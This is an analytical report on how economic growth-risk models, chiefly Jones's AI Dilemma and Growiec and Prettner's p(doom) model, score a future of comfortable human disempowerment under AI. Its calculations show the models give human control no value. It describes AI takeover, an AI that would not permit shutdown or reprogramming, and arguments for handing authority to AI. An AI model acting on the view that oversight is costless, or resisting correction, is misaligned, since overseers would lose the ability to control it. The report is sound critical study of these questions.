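# How standard AI growth-risk models score a world of comfortable human disempowerment

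## What do growth-risk models measure, and what is comfortable disempowerment?

Economists use formal growth-risk models to weigh AI-driven economic growth against the chance of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The models score each possible future, usually by how much people consume and whether they are alive. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses such models to work out when a society should continue developing AI and when it should stop. Most of the discussion concerns two outcomes, great wealth and human extinction or catastrophe. It is less obvious how to score a world in which people survive and get rich but no longer run their own affairs.

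Comfortable disempowerment is a lasting state in which people live in material abundance and safety but can no longer direct or correct the institutions that govern them. AI systems competently make the laws and run the economy, and people cannot take back control. In the comparison case, the human-steered world, incomes, lifespans and safety from disaster are the same, but people can change their laws, replace their leaders and rewrite the rules of their economy.

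### What counts as comfortable disempowerment

Three conditions have to hold together. First, abundance has to reach people, not just show up in output statistics. If AI does nearly all the work, wages shrink towards nothing, so people need another income, such as company shares or a basic income from the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people keep a lot of wealth and purchasing power while their economic influence fades. It calls the situation "absolute disempowerment" if people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich on paper, and that fails the first condition.

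Survival also has to be secure, meaning that the systems in charge won't neglect or kill people later. This is a strong assumption, and Kulveit and colleagues think a loss of influence could plausibly end in extinction. But without this assumption, any comparison with the human-steered world would mix up people's loss of control with any danger to their lives.

Finally, in comfortable disempowerment people have no way to take control back. Delegation is different because it can be reversed. A parliament that hands interest rates to an independent central bank can pass a law to take the decision back, and a government that lets AI systems run its tax office has only delegated the work if it can still shut them off. People living under dictatorships come close to a permanent loss of control, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst historical regimes still relied on human beings,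 which left people some influence over those regimes.

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a vision of comfortable disempowerment common among AI developers in San Francisco, in which people become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct. One employee of a large AI lab told Teslo that this was not his preferred outcome, but that it was still much better than the one he feared most, that everyone might die. He was informally ranking futures, much as a growth-risk model does with numbers.

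### Handover and drift

A society could give up control on purpose. Supporters argue that if AI systems can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, keeping people in charge leads to avoidable deaths, and insisting on it starts to look irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than any human. On Teslo's reading, the writer Scott Alexander holds close to the most extreme version of this view. He would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction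 if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned (roughly, that it would pursue what is good for them).

Many people in the industry say they disagree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, also quotes him as saying that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, publicly opposed any handover of society to AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman treat human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Teslo raises the more basic objections that it is unclear how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, or at what point most of humanity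 would have consented to its rule.

The other route needs no decision. Companies and governments pass one task after another to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, those who hold back fall behind, and eventually the people nominally in charge have little influence left. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks that much of the industry quietly expects something like this. He calls it the "silent consensus", and he told a Harvard audience that people hold this view because the outcome seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good. *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) also reports that he doubts it because someone who held this view five or ten years ago, and was told what today's AI can do, would probably have predicted far more joblessness than there is. Ball conceded that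 he could be wrong.

The definition of comfortable disempowerment concerns only where a society ends up. Whether people vote for a handover or drift into one, they can end up with the same incomes, the same lifespans and the same lack of a way back. The route does matter for some judgements, because people who vote for a handover have consented to it, unlike people who drift into one.

### Steering a society and running one's own life

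People who have lost collective control may keep much of their everyday freedom. They might still choose where to live, whom to marry, what to believe and how to spend the day, perhaps with more options than anyone has now. But they cannot act together to change the rules.

Castro separates whether machines should govern people from whether people should let machines do more of their work, analysis and decision-making. Public argument tends to blur this distinction, partly because so much of it is about "free will". A passenger in a self-driving car gives up steering but still picks the destination. Someone who can never again help change the traffic laws has given up a different kind of control, even if every journey goes well.

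Buying coffee gives the shopper a small pleasure and has a tiny effect on what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues count boycotts, strikes and buying in line with one's values among the ways people deliberately steer an economy, and they put consumer spending at around 70% of US GDP. If that share fell close to zero because nearly all economic activity served the AI systems' own operations, shoppers would still get their coffee, but their preferences would no longer shape much of the economy.

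### How a growth-risk model produces a score

Economists use a number called flow utility to represent how well a year goes for one person. They write it as u(c), where c is the person's consumption, which includes food, housing, travel and anything else money buys.

Each extra dollar of consumption raises flow utility by less than the one before. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones says an extra thousand dollars is really valuable to a poor person and less valuable to a rich one. The size of the difference depends on the curvature, γ (gamma). With γ at 1, an extra thousand dollars adds about 4 times as much utility for someone who consumes $10,000 a year as for someone who consumes $40,000, which is about the US average in Jones's paper. With γ at 2, it adds about 15 times as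 much (own calculation, using the formula below).

Death counts as zero. That is a convention, and any other number would do as a baseline. But once death is zero, a year of life has to come out above zero, or dying would be the better option. With γ above 1, the part of the formula that depends on consumption is negative, so economists add a life constant, ū, to lift the total:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

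When γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c. When γ is above 1, the second term rises towards zero as consumption grows but never reaches it, so flow utility stays below ū however rich people become.

Scoring a whole future means adding up a lot of these person-years. For this, economists imagine a social planner, a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest total expected welfare. No such official exists, and the planner is only a device for doing the sum. In each year the planner adds together the flow utility of everyone alive, and then adds the years together, giving later years less weight. The discount rate, ρ (rho), sets how much less. At 1% a year, a year of life 70 years from now counts for about half as much as the same year today. With N(t) people alive at time t, each consuming c(t), total welfare is:

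U = ∫ e^(−ρt) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt, running from today into the indefinite future

If population and consumption stay constant, this simplifies to N · u(c) / ρ. At a discount rate of 1%, the entire future is then worth a hundred times the present year. Lifespans affect the score through N(t). If AI cures diseases and people live longer, more people are alive at any given time, so the score rises even if nobody gets richer.

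Suppose that adopting AI also carries a one-time probability δ (delta) of killing everyone immediately. Extinction scores zero because nobody is left to have any utility, so the expected score of adopting AI is (1 − δ) times the welfare of the world in which AI goes well. The planner adopts AI if this score is higher than the welfare of a world without it. The risk cutoff, δ*, is the largest δ at which the planner would still adopt AI.

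The planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces a 10% risk either way. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two cases differ, and that taking this feeling seriously could lead to more caution about extinction.

### What a year of life is worth

The trade-off between growth and survival depends heavily on how much being alive is worth compared with a higher income. Economists estimate this from the value of a statistical life, the money value of preventing one death. They infer that value from how much people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, or accept in return for small increases.

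Suppose that a thousand workers each take a job with an extra 1-in-1,000 chance of death, and each demands an extra $10,000 in pay for it. On average, one of them will die, and together they receive $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure describes how people treat small risks, not an amount for which any of them agreed to die. Pay for dangerous jobs is one source of evidence, and *The Value of Life*, an article from the University of Chicago's business school, adds where people choose to live and whether they smoke.

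Jones values the life of a 40-year-old American, who might live another 40 years, at about $10 million. That makes each year of life worth around $250,000, or roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. He then chooses the life constant ū so that a year of life today has this value. With γ at 2 and current average US consumption set to 1, ū is 7. The model therefore represents the benefit of being alive with a single number, which Jones calibrates to the prices people put on small risks to themselves.

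### From health spending to AI

Economists developed this way of valuing life for other purposes and only later applied it to AI. Sherwin Rosen argued in 1988 that the gap in utility between being alive and being dead is essential to how people value risks to their lives. Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel applied the approach to medical research and found that future innovations that reduce mortality would have enormous economic value. They valued an extra year of life by what people gain from living it, through consumption and time, rather than by what they would earn. Hall and Jones (2007) used similar reasoning to argue that health spending takes a growing share of income because, as people get richer, extra consumption quickly loses value to them but extra years of life do not.

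If life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, then at some point growth may not be worth its dangers. Jones made this argument in an earlier paper on growth and safety, where the dangers included nuclear weapons and biohazards. He found that for a large class of conventional utility functions, safety eventually takes priority over growth, and in some cases the best growth rate falls to zero.

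AI raises the same problem with larger potential gains and losses. US growth has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years, and Jones considers what would happen if AI increased it to 10%. But a substantial group of AI researchers warns that AI might wipe out humanity. Jones suspects that growth and risk go together, since an AI capable of transforming the economy is also the kind most likely to be dangerous. That makes it hard to model them separately. He intends the results to sharpen thinking about the trade-off, not to serve as predictions or policy advice, and for that purpose it matters what the score includes.

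People have the same incomes, lifespans and safety in the human-steered world and the comfortably disempowered one. Suppose a planner scores both worlds with the same ρ, γ and ū. Which features of a future can change its score?

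## How does Jones's model score such a future?

In Jones's model, a future's score depends on its population, its birth and death rates, how much people consume and how fast their consumption grows. The chance that AI kills everyone then scales the score down. The score doesn't depend on who runs the institutions, so a human-steered world and a comfortably disempowered one score differently only if they differ in one of these other factors.

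### Running AI for a while, then stopping

The only choice in the first of Jones's two models is how many years, T, to run the AI. Each year raises consumption by g, which he sets at 10%, and carries a small risk δ of ending the world. (In his second model, δ is instead a one-time probability, as in the definition of the risk cutoff.) For simplicity, all T years of growth and risk happen at once. The world survives with probability e^(−δT), and the survivors then consume c₀·e^(gT) for ever, where c₀ is consumption today.

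One more year of AI gives everyone an extra g of consumption, at a risk δ of losing their whole future. To compare the two, Jones expresses the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

Here u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. For an average American today, v is about 6. The planner keeps the AI running as long as δ·v(c) is below g, and stops at the consumption level c* where

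v(c*) = g/δ

As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and another 10% matters less to them. Population and the discount rate drop out of the rule, since they scale the loss and the gain equally.

With δ at 1%, g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility. With log utility (γ = 1) and today's consumption set to 1, v(c) is 6 + log c, so log c has to rise by 4. Consumption then grows by a factor of about 55, roughly the gap between the US and the poorest countries today. This takes 40 years, during which the risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. The planner accepts this risk because flow utility rises from 6 to 10, and a 67% chance of 10 is better than a certain 6.

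With γ at 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches g/δ = 10 when c is 11/7. The planner therefore runs the AI for four and a half years, raising consumption by 57% and accepting a 4% risk of extinction. With γ at 3, consumption rises by 27% and the risk is 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, even with log utility. Jones says the two yearly risks are "completely made up" and serve only to illustrate the trade-off.

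### The richer model and its cutoffs

In the second model AI raises growth permanently and may also lower mortality, and δ is the one-time extinction risk of adopting it. People are born at rate b and die at rate m, so the population grows at b − m. Consumption per person grows at g. With N₀ people at the start, Jones adds up everyone's discounted flow utility and gets:

U(g, m) = N₀ū / (ρ − b + m) + [N₀c₀^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)] · 1 / (ρ − b + m + (γ − 1)g)

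The first term is the score the population would get if everyone lived at the ceiling ū from the first day. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and subtracts what people miss out on while they are still getting rich. Faster growth shrinks that shortfall. Lower mortality affects the score mostly by shrinking the first term's denominator.

The risk cutoff compares this score with and without AI:

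δ* = 1 − U(no AI) / U(AI)

For the world without AI, Jones assumes 2% growth and 1% mortality a year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. He sets ρ − b at 1% and chooses ū so that a year of life today is again worth six years of consumption. With AI, growth is either 10% or infinite straight away (a "singularity"), and mortality either stays at 1% or halves, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. These are the resulting cutoffs:

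| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that much of economics uses a γ above 1. With γ at 2, even infinite consumption raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises the paper similarly, saying that explosive growth outweighs the risk only if utility is close to logarithmic or people expect to live much longer.

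In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) gave lower cutoffs for 10% growth: 2% with γ at 2 and 0.5% with γ at 3. He still put the cutoff at 25% if AI also halves mortality. The calculations below use the 2023 working paper because its formula and inputs reproduce its table exactly. A lower cutoff makes the planner more reluctant to adopt AI, but if two AI futures differ only in growth, the faster-growing one still scores higher because more consumption always raises utility.

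Poorer people have more to gain from growth, and Jones says they should be readier than rich people to gamble on much higher living standards. If a country starts with half the average US consumption and everything else stays the same, the cutoff for 10% growth with γ at 2 rises from 4.9% to 10% (own calculation).

### How "left behind" drops out

Jones writes in his introduction that humans could be "left behind or even annihilated" by an AI that is smarter than people and not aligned with their goals. His equations include only annihilation. With probability δ every human dies, and otherwise everyone gets richer. The abstract of the published version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024, *American Economic Review: Insights*), also describes the danger more broadly than death, as "catastrophic outcomes, even possibly human extinction".

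Other papers also mention loss of control but model only extinction. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's question about control: "How do we have power over entities more powerful than us, forever?" But Jones then models a one-time risk of extinction, which he treats the way he and his co-authors had treated deaths from Covid-19. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) states in a footnote that existential risk includes AI permanently disempowering people without killing them, then limits its analysis to extinction. Exceptions include Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which defines the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control.

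Modeling extinction alone is practical because extinction has a clear score of zero, and economists have decades of evidence on what people will pay to avoid dying. But the calculation then has to include a world of living, prosperous people in the branch where AI goes well.

If δ covered every catastrophe, including disempowerment, comfortable disempowerment would score zero, the same as everyone being dead, even though the people in it are healthy and rich and may be enjoying themselves. The arithmetic would still work, but the calibration wouldn't support this use of δ, because ū comes from the prices people put on small risks of death.

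### The scores

Jones never scores comfortable disempowerment, but his formula needs only a growth rate and a mortality rate for it. The scores from here on are own calculations with his inputs. Set γ at 2, ū at 7, ρ − b at 1%, and both starting consumption and starting population at 1. Flow utility is then 7 − 1/c, and the formula becomes:

U = 7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g)

The model gives a score per person alive at the start. The score counts the whole future and any later change in population. One unit is worth about a year of average consumption today, and a year of life at today's standard of living is worth six units.

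In a human-steered world that never adopts AI, mortality is 1% and growth is 2%. The first term is then 7/0.02 = 350 and the second is 1/0.04 = 25, so the score is 350 − 25 = 325.

If comfortable disempowerment brings 10% growth and mortality stays at 1%, the first term is still 350 and the second falls to 1/0.12, or 8.3, so the score is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. If AI also halves mortality, the first term rises to 7/0.015 = 466.7 and the second is 1/0.115 = 8.7, for a score of 458. With infinite consumption and mortality at 1%, the second term disappears and the score is 350, compared with 0 for extinction.

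| Future | Growth | Mortality | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | none | none | set at zero | 0 |
| Human-steered, no AI | 2% | 1% | 350 − 25 | 325 |
| Human-steered, AI with slower growth | 5% | 1% | 350 − 14.3 | 335.7 |
| Human-steered, AI at full speed | 10% | 1% | 350 − 8.3 | 341.7 |
| Comfortable disempowerment | 10% | 1% | 350 − 8.3 | 341.7 |
| Infinite consumption, whoever steers | infinite | 1% | 350 − 0 | 350 |
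| Comfortable disempowerment with longer lives | 10% | 0.5% | 466.7 − 8.7 | 458 |

So the planner prefers comfortable disempowerment to a human-steered world without AI, and would accept up to a 4.9% chance of killing everyone to get it (1 − 325/341.7). With halved mortality, the limit rises to 29% (1 − 325/458). Both cutoffs are Jones's own, and only the description of the survivors' world has changed.

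The probability of disempowerment doesn't affect the planner's decision. Suppose that if AI doesn't kill everyone, people lose control with probability q and keep it otherwise. Both worlds score 341.7, so their average is 341.7 whatever q is. A planner certain that adopting AI would end human control would use the same 4.9% cutoff as one certain that it wouldn't.

### An exact tie

If growth and mortality are the same, the human-steered and disempowered worlds get the same score for any γ, ū or discount rate, because the same numbers go into the same formula. Giving the two worlds different scores would require adding something to the model, such as a value for control itself.

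Until then, the planner would pay nothing to keep humans in control. Suppose human control costs 1% of everyone's consumption each year, to pay for elections, audits and officials who check what the AI systems are doing. The shortfall of 8.3 grows by about 1%, and the human-steered world drops from 341.67 to 341.58. That small loss is enough for the planner to choose disempowerment, and so is an extra one-in-a-million chance of extinction under human control. The planner also wouldn't pay anything to hand control over, so it chooses whichever arrangement is slightly richer or safer.

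More detailed measures of how well people live wouldn't necessarily break the tie. In his San Francisco talk, Jones described a measure he had worked on that adds life expectancy, leisure and inequality to consumption. France has about two-thirds of US GDP per person but scores close to the US on this measure, because the French live longer, work less and have less inequality. The measure doesn't include control, so two societies with equal consumption, life expectancy, leisure and inequality would still tie, even if only one of them could change its own laws.

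### When human control slows growth

Keeping people in charge might well slow growth. Jones told the San Francisco audience that people may decide they want humans to run all companies, or a human to check the AI's decisions. The check would then become a bottleneck, and the person doing it would still be well paid. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) calls such bottlenecks "weak links". For example, computers calculate at enormous speed, but people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. A society that insists on human decisions deliberately keeps some weak links, and Jones argues that growth accelerates only once the vast majority of them are gone.

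If this cuts growth from 10% to 5%, the second term is 1/0.07 = 14.3, and the human-steered world scores 335.7. That is still far above the score of the world without AI, but 6 units below that of comfortable disempowerment, a gap worth about one year of life at today's standard. The planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 1.7% to move from the slower human-steered world to the faster one that people don't control.

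A gap of 6 is less than 2% of the total score. It is small because people in the human-steered world, at 5% growth, also get rich, just later. The difference in flow utility peaks at a quarter of a unit a year after about 14 years, when people in the human-steered world consume twice as much as an average American today and people in the disempowered world consume four times as much. After 50 years they consume 12 times and 148 times as much, and the difference has fallen to 0.08. The planner still prefers the disempowered world, because the model subtracts nothing for the loss of human control.

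The 10% figure is also generous, since Jones chose it to give AI the benefit of the doubt and applies it from the first day. In his newer simulations with Christopher Tonetti, growth could "explode", the word used in Jones's February 2026 slides, but slowly, because weak links hold it back. A Princeton summary gives a delay of 75 years. If growth stays at 2% for 75 years in both worlds, then rises to 10% in one and 5% in the other, the gap shrinks from 6 units to about 0.3, but disempowerment still scores higher.

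### Why longer lives count for more than wealth

A year of life today has a flow utility of 6, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. Wealth can therefore add at most 1 unit to a year that someone was going to live anyway, while an extra year of life in a rich society adds almost 7.

In Jones's model, lower mortality can raise the score far more than extra consumption. At 10% growth, halving mortality adds about 116 units, while going from 10% growth to infinite consumption adds only 8. Raising life expectancy from 100 to about 110 years at 2% growth is worth as much to the planner as permanently raising growth from 2% to 10%.

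Lower mortality also offsets extinction risk directly. Jones says the two are "in the same units," whereas extra consumption counts only through a utility function with a ceiling. If someone faces a yearly mortality rate m from ordinary causes and a yearly risk δ from AI, only the sum m + δ affects their chance of surviving. As Jones said in San Francisco, "I don't care what kills me, I care about not dying." He had thought he might accept a risk of half a percent, and was surprised that the prospect of halving mortality could raise his answer to 25%.

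Small differences in mortality can greatly affect the choice between the two worlds. Suppose AI systems running the hospitals and drug regulators cut mortality to 0.5%, while more cautious human institutions cut it only to 0.6%. Life expectancy is then 200 years in the disempowered world and 167 in the human-steered one. With 10% growth in both, the scores are 458 and 428.9. The gap of 29 is about five times the loss when human control halves growth. Supporters of a deliberate handover argue that keeping people in charge would lead to more deaths. If they are right, the planner will also prefer the handover.

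The planner can also have a strong reason to keep people in charge, but only if that keeps more of them alive. The human-steered world with 5% growth and a life expectancy of 100 years scores 6 units lower than disempowerment. If human oversight prevented enough fatal mistakes to raise life expectancy to about 103.5 years, the two would score the same.

Part of the gain from lower mortality may come from a larger population. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so cutting mortality from 1% to 0.5% permanently raises population growth by half a percentage point a year. After a century there are about 65% more people than otherwise. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) argues that fixing the birth rate is silly, since an AI able to double lifespans could surely change the number of births too. Once births can change, only the population growth rate matters, so the planner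 values additional people as much as longer lives and would accept almost any risk for fast enough population growth.

Jones anticipated part of this objection. In his second example, the same number of people are born each year, everyone lives for a fixed number of years, and there is no discounting. Doubling the lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time, and the planner accepts up to a 50% risk of extinction in exchange for that doubling. This example removes endless population growth, but the planner is still counting a larger population. It's also possible to remove the new people altogether without changing any of the scores, because the birth rate b and the discount rate ρ appear in the formula only as the difference ρ − b. In a world with no births and a discount rate of 1%, the whole 116-unit gain goes to people who are already alive.

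Readers who want extra people to count less can change the scoring, as harsimony did for an AI that raises population growth from 1% to 2%. If twice as many people count for twice as much, the planner accepts a 52% risk of extinction. The accepted risk falls to 36% if value rises with the logarithm of population, and to 8% with a more sharply curved function, because extra people then add almost nothing at today's population. These changes don't distinguish between the two worlds here, because both have the same number of people.

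Giving more weight to the distant future doesn't separate them either. Jones tries this by lowering ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption. If AI brings only wealth, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, since there is more future to lose. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%. In that case the human-steered world without AI scores about 1,230, and comfortable disempowerment scores 14,000. The planner counts every year of that disempowered future at the full 7, even though humans never regain control.

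## Do models that include AI takeover or other harms score it differently?

Jones's formula does not include who runs the institutions, but other economists include AI takeover in their models. Comfortable disempowerment scores higher than any other future in the most detailed of these models.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what follows the arrival of transformative AI, their term for AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people and so replace human labour entirely. The term p(doom) is shorthand for the probability that AI wipes out humanity. The figures here come from the paper's April 2026 revision.

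### From arrival to doom or cornucopia

Growiec and Prettner arrange the possible futures as a tree with four branching points, each with its own probability:

1. Transformative AI arrives within some chosen period (p₁). If it doesn't, growth continues much as before.
2. AI takes over (p₂). It then makes the most important decisions and people can't interfere, whether its goals are good or bad for them. Without a takeover, growth speeds up somewhat but doesn't explode.
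3. The AI's goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃). People then die out, for instance because the AI uses the energy and materials they need to live.
4. The AI starts out with good goals but isn't corrigible (p₄), so it fails to adjust them when circumstances change or side effects appear. This also ends in doom, only later.

If AI takes over and is both aligned and corrigible, the result is what they call "cornucopia", a world of enormous and growing wealth in which humanity survives indefinitely. The probability of doom adds up the two bad routes:

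p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If transformative AI is certain to arrive and take over, and p₃ and p₄ are both 10%, misalignment adds 10 percentage points to the probability of doom and a lack of corrigibility adds another 9, leaving an 81% chance of cornucopia. If the chance of takeover is 50%, the probability of doom halves to 9.5%, because Growiec and Prettner assume that AI poses no existential risk unless it takes over.

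AI safety researchers usually call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Growiec and Prettner use the word for an AI that updates its own understanding of human welfare as it learns, without people correcting it, and keeps its goals intact while it improves itself. They expect that an AI in control of critical decisions wouldn't let anyone switch it off or reprogram it, and they treat takeover as irreversible because AI's abilities would grow so much faster than people's. In cornucopia, people are therefore rich and safe but can't take back control, which is comfortable disempowerment apart from the question of how the wealth is shared.

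### Why the growth explosion requires a takeover

In this model, producing anything takes hardware, which does the physical work, and software, which supplies the instructions. Hardware includes machines and computers, and software includes human thinking as well as computer programs. The two are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

If some of the thinking has to be human, output depends on the stock of machines, K, and on the amount of human thinking available. The latter is the product of the level of technology A, skill per person h and population N. Leaving out constants:

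Y = F(K, A·h·N)

A society can keep adding machines but can't copy human brains, so human thinking becomes the bottleneck. Long-run growth then depends on technology that makes people more productive. Growiec and Prettner put this growth at 1.75% a year, based on historical data.

Once programs can do all cognitive work, the bottleneck disappears. Digital software runs on computers, which are part of K, so adding computers adds both hardware and software. Output becomes roughly proportional to K, so the economy can grow as fast as it accumulates computers and robots. Growiec and Prettner consider 20% to 30% a year plausible, in line with the historical growth of computing power, and simulate rates from 5% to 40%.

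Takeover is part of the model because thinking includes managing companies, governing countries and commanding armies. If people keep these jobs, all automated work has to wait for them. Growiec and Prettner conclude that explosive growth "in fact requires AI takeover".

The argument is stronger for everyday management than for the power to change institutions. A company that needs a person to approve every order will be slow, but a legislature can meet a few times a year and still replace the system that approves orders. Growiec and Prettner also cite Growiec's earlier result that fully automating either production or research is enough for an explosion. A society could perhaps automate all its research and keep the power to redirect it.

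They also argue that competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI would make human control unsustainable in the long run. This argument doesn't show that rapid growth is technically impossible under human control.

The calibration also favors takeover. According to the tree, transformative AI without a takeover brings faster growth than no transformative AI. But the calculations use 1.75% growth for every world without a takeover, so the human-steered world gets almost none of the benefits of advanced AI.

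### Cornucopia's score

Growiec and Prettner assume that in cornucopia the AI chooses how much to consume and how much to invest so as to maximise

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(C(t)) dt

They note that a benevolent human planner facing no extinction risk would maximise the same thing. Takeover scores higher only because it brings faster growth. If people could grow the automated economy as fast as the AI does, the two worlds would score the same, as they do in Jones's model.

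Both versions of the paper say that an aligned takeover is "always strictly preferred" to no takeover because growth speeds up without any additional costs or risks. That is true only if losing control isn't a cost.

Cornucopia's scoring advantage depends on the curvature γ (θ in the paper). The table uses the paper's baseline discount rate of 3% and 30% growth after takeover. The cutoffs come from the paper, and the scores are this report's calculations, using a starting consumption level that reproduces the paper's results. Scores are in different units for each value of γ, so they are comparable only within a row.

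| Curvature (γ) | Score without takeover | Score of cornucopia | Largest accepted chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 3,280 | infinite | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 378 | 692 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 66.43 | 66.62 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 33.3329 | 33.3333 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner regard 1.5 as a realistic value. At that value, cornucopia scores only 0.28% higher than the human-steered world, so the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance of extinction to get it. Yet the planner would also give up 95% of everyone's consumption in every future year to live in cornucopia (own calculation). Both figures make sense if people are already so rich that extra consumption hardly matters.

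People in this model are indeed very rich from the start. The utility function is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

Flow utility is zero when consumption, C, is 1, which Growiec and Prettner interpret as bare subsistence. Reproducing their table requires starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence (own calculation). With γ at 1.5, flow utility then starts at 99.5% of its ceiling, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's calibration. Using Jones's value here, with everything else unchanged, raises the accepted risk from 0.28% to about 16% (own calculation). The planner's extreme caution therefore depends heavily on this scaling, but cornucopia scores higher than the human-steered world on either scale.

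If human-steered societies can grow 10% a year instead of 1.75%, the accepted risk falls from 0.28% to 0.10% (own calculation). The planner still prefers the takeover, because growth under it is higher still, at 30%.

The probability that people lose control doesn't affect the decision in Jones's model, but it does in Growiec and Prettner's. As long as the chance of doom after a takeover is below the cutoff, a higher probability of takeover raises the expected score, so the planner prefers that people lose control. Above the cutoff, it lowers the score. Growiec and Prettner think the actual chance is far above the cutoff. They cite AI company leaders who put p(doom) at 10% to 25%, and they conclude that society should spend much more on safety research. Their paper warns against takeover mostly because of the risk of death.

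### A good the AI isn't told about

An example that Growiec and Prettner take from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows how a world could score highly despite a loss that the model doesn't measure. Suppose people need two kinds of consumption, C₁ and C₂, but the AI's goal includes only C₁. Producing C₂ uses resources without advancing that goal, so the AI produces as little of it as possible. If C₂ is fresh water or oxygen, everyone dies, and the model records a catastrophe.

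Suppose C₂ is the ability to change one's government. The AI's goal, u(C), doesn't include it. If elections and audits use any time or resources, the AI has a reason to drop them. Survival stays at 100% because losing elections doesn't kill anyone, and consumption keeps growing, so the outcome gets the same score as cornucopia.

The AI in the paper's equations maximises consumption, so it wouldn't give control back to people. The paper also describes the AI as "perfectly aligned with human flourishing", and a defender could reply that such an AI would notice that people value control and give it back. That may be right, but the takeover would then be over, and growth would slow if human decisions slow the economy, as the model assumes.

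Growiec and Prettner acknowledge a related problem with the AI's goal itself. An AI that maximises total welfare might create a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. One that maximises average welfare might keep the population small, by means that they say could range from birth control to killing. One that considers only the welfare of the worst-off person would redistribute until everyone had the same. They conclude that many people could end up in a dystopia even if the AI's goals match human goals in principle.

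A high score doesn't guarantee that cornucopia is comfortable for everyone, because the calculations track consumption but not how people share it. If humans were still in control, people who disliked the results could vote for a different way of weighing one person's welfare against another's, but after a takeover they would have to rely on the AI to notice the problem.

### Loss of agency as a cause of death

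Growiec and Prettner include loss of control as a harm in their paper. They list three kinds of side effects that could build up as an AI-run economy grows. The first is a triggering event, such as a nuclear war or the release of a lethal bioweapon. The second is a threat to human bodies, such as pollution or climate change. The third is a threat to human minds, including losing agency and purpose in an automated world, losing social ties, and suffering under AI rule.

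All three enter the model the same way. They raise m(t), the risk of extinction at time t, which lowers the probability M(t) that humanity is still alive. The score becomes

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) · M(t) · u(C(t)) dt

Loss of agency can lower this score only through M(t). A year lived without any agency still counts as the full u(C). If everyone under AI rule is miserable but nobody dies of it, the score is the same as for cornucopia.

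If takeover adds even a small risk of extinction, its score falls sharply. With γ at 1.5, a constant extra extinction risk of about 1 in 12,000 a year cancels the whole advantage of cornucopia (own calculation). At that rate, humanity would last another 12,000 years on average. A planner using this score would therefore reject takeover because of a risk that few people would notice in their lifetimes, while ignoring the misery of billions of survivors.

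Growiec and Prettner write that such side effects might lead to the "permanent incapacitation of humanity" instead of extinction, and they compare this to a scenario by the physicist Max Tegmark in which humans are kept like zoo animals. They also count permanent disempowerment as a form of doom. But their equations treat people as either dead or alive with the full benefit of their consumption, so survivors never get a lower utility for being disempowered.

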